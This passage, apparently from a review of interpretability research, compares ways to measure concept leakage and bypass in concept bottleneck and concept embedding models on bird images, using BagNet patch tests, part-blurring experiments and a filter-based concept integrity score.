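The choice of annotation also changes CTL. Suppose half the species have an attribute, and the per-photograph annotation differs from the species-level label at random 18% of the time. A learned concept that copies the species-level label has 1 bit of information about the species, while the per-photograph annotation has 0.32 bits. The concept's CTL is therefore zero when measured against the species-level label and 0.09 when measured against the per-photograph annotation.

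Saralajew and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the species from each model's exact concept scores, from those scores rounded to yes or no and, for the CEM, from its internal vectors. The table gives species accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own head | Exact scores | Rounded scores | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
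| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | n/a |
| Per species | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Per species | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | n/a |

The *bypass gap* is the difference between the model's own accuracy and the accuracy from its exact scores. For the CEM it was 15.3 points with per-photograph labels and 7.2 with species-level labels. A CBM's head receives only the concept scores, so its true gap is zero. Its measured gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points must come from differences between the new classifier and the model's own head, so they roughly indicate the method's error.

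A bypass gap should also reveal the bypass in a model such as ECBM, since its displayed concepts contribute little to its predictions. CTL on displayed probabilities can't detect a bypass, as the earlier results for CEMs also showed.

To find out where the species information in the scores comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept could use. They replaced an ordinary image network, ResNet50, with BagNets, whose features each depend on a small square patch. They trained the models only on species-level concept labels, then used a linear classifier to predict the species from the models' fixed scores.

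| Image network | Patch width | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No small-patch limit | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

They conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. Some of the fall must have another cause, because concept accuracy also dropped, and less accurate concepts carry less information about the species even without leakage. Adding the task loss to BagNet-33 raised species accuracy to 55.0% while concept accuracy fell to 70.6%. This is better evidence of leakage, because the scores predicted the species better while predicting their own concepts worse.

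The audit describes BagNet-33's 42.8% as close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the two figures use different labels. The scores of a BagNet-33 trained on per-photograph labels gave only 25.2%.

Small patches also show which part of the bird produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's strongest patch lay near the correct body part, within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. With species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and so to every species-level label.

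They also blurred the relevant body part and measured the change in the concept score. In the BagNet model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

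No score based only on $\hat{c}$, $c$ and $y$ can detect this problem. Suppose the black-wings variable copies the species-level annotation exactly but gets its value from the bird's head. Its own-concept score is 1, and its CTL and ICL are zero. It also meets the strict condition of Almudévar and colleagues, because it contains no information about the image beyond the annotation. Per-photograph annotations would expose some of these errors, such as those in photographs where the wings are hidden. Blurring the wings directly tests whether the variable gets its value from them, and CTL can then show whether it also carries too much information about the species.

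### How the network organises the evidence

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look further inside the network, at its *filters*, units that each respond to a visual pattern. They sort the filters into 16 groups with similar activity and calculate the absolute correlation $Q_{u,i}$ between filter $u$ and annotated concept $i$. Two measures describe the result:

- *Group coherence* is high when the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept. For each filter, it divides the correlation with the group's main concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept. The score averages these ratios within each group and then over the groups.
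- *Concept coverage* is high when the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. If four of the ten filters relevant to black wings are in that concept's main group, its coverage is 0.4.

The *concept integrity score* is the square root of their product, so a model scores well only if both are high. Huang and colleagues compared a CBM and a CEM with another CBM trained to keep filters similar within groups and different between groups.

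| Dataset | CBM | CEM | CBM trained for grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.617 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.341 | 0.367 | 0.403 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.406 | 0.353 | 0.439 |

The integrity scores and accuracy rank the models differently. On CUB, the CEM had slightly higher concept accuracy than the ordinary CBM (91.5% against 90.8%) and higher task accuracy (68.8% against 65.3%), but its filters were more scattered. All the values come from one training run, so small differences may not be reliable. The third model's lead is unsurprising, since its training rewards the kind of grouping the score measures.

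A group of filters can have high coherence even if its filters don't distinguish between related concepts. If a filter has a correlation of 0.6 with black wings and 0.5 with black tails, it contributes 0.83 to the coherence of a group whose main concept is black tails. Many CUB attributes occur in the same species, so filters that recognise a species can look coherent.

Integrity and leakage are separate properties. The score describes features in an earlier layer, which could be neatly grouped while the final black-wings variable still identifies all 200 species, or scattered while that variable exactly copies the annotation. Huang and colleagues report that models with higher integrity were less sensitive to background changes and responded better to corrections, but they also say that integrity doesn't establish that the filters use the intended visual evidence. A tidy group of filters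 that predicts wing colour from the bird's head would pass their test, and finding the fault would still require blurring the wings.
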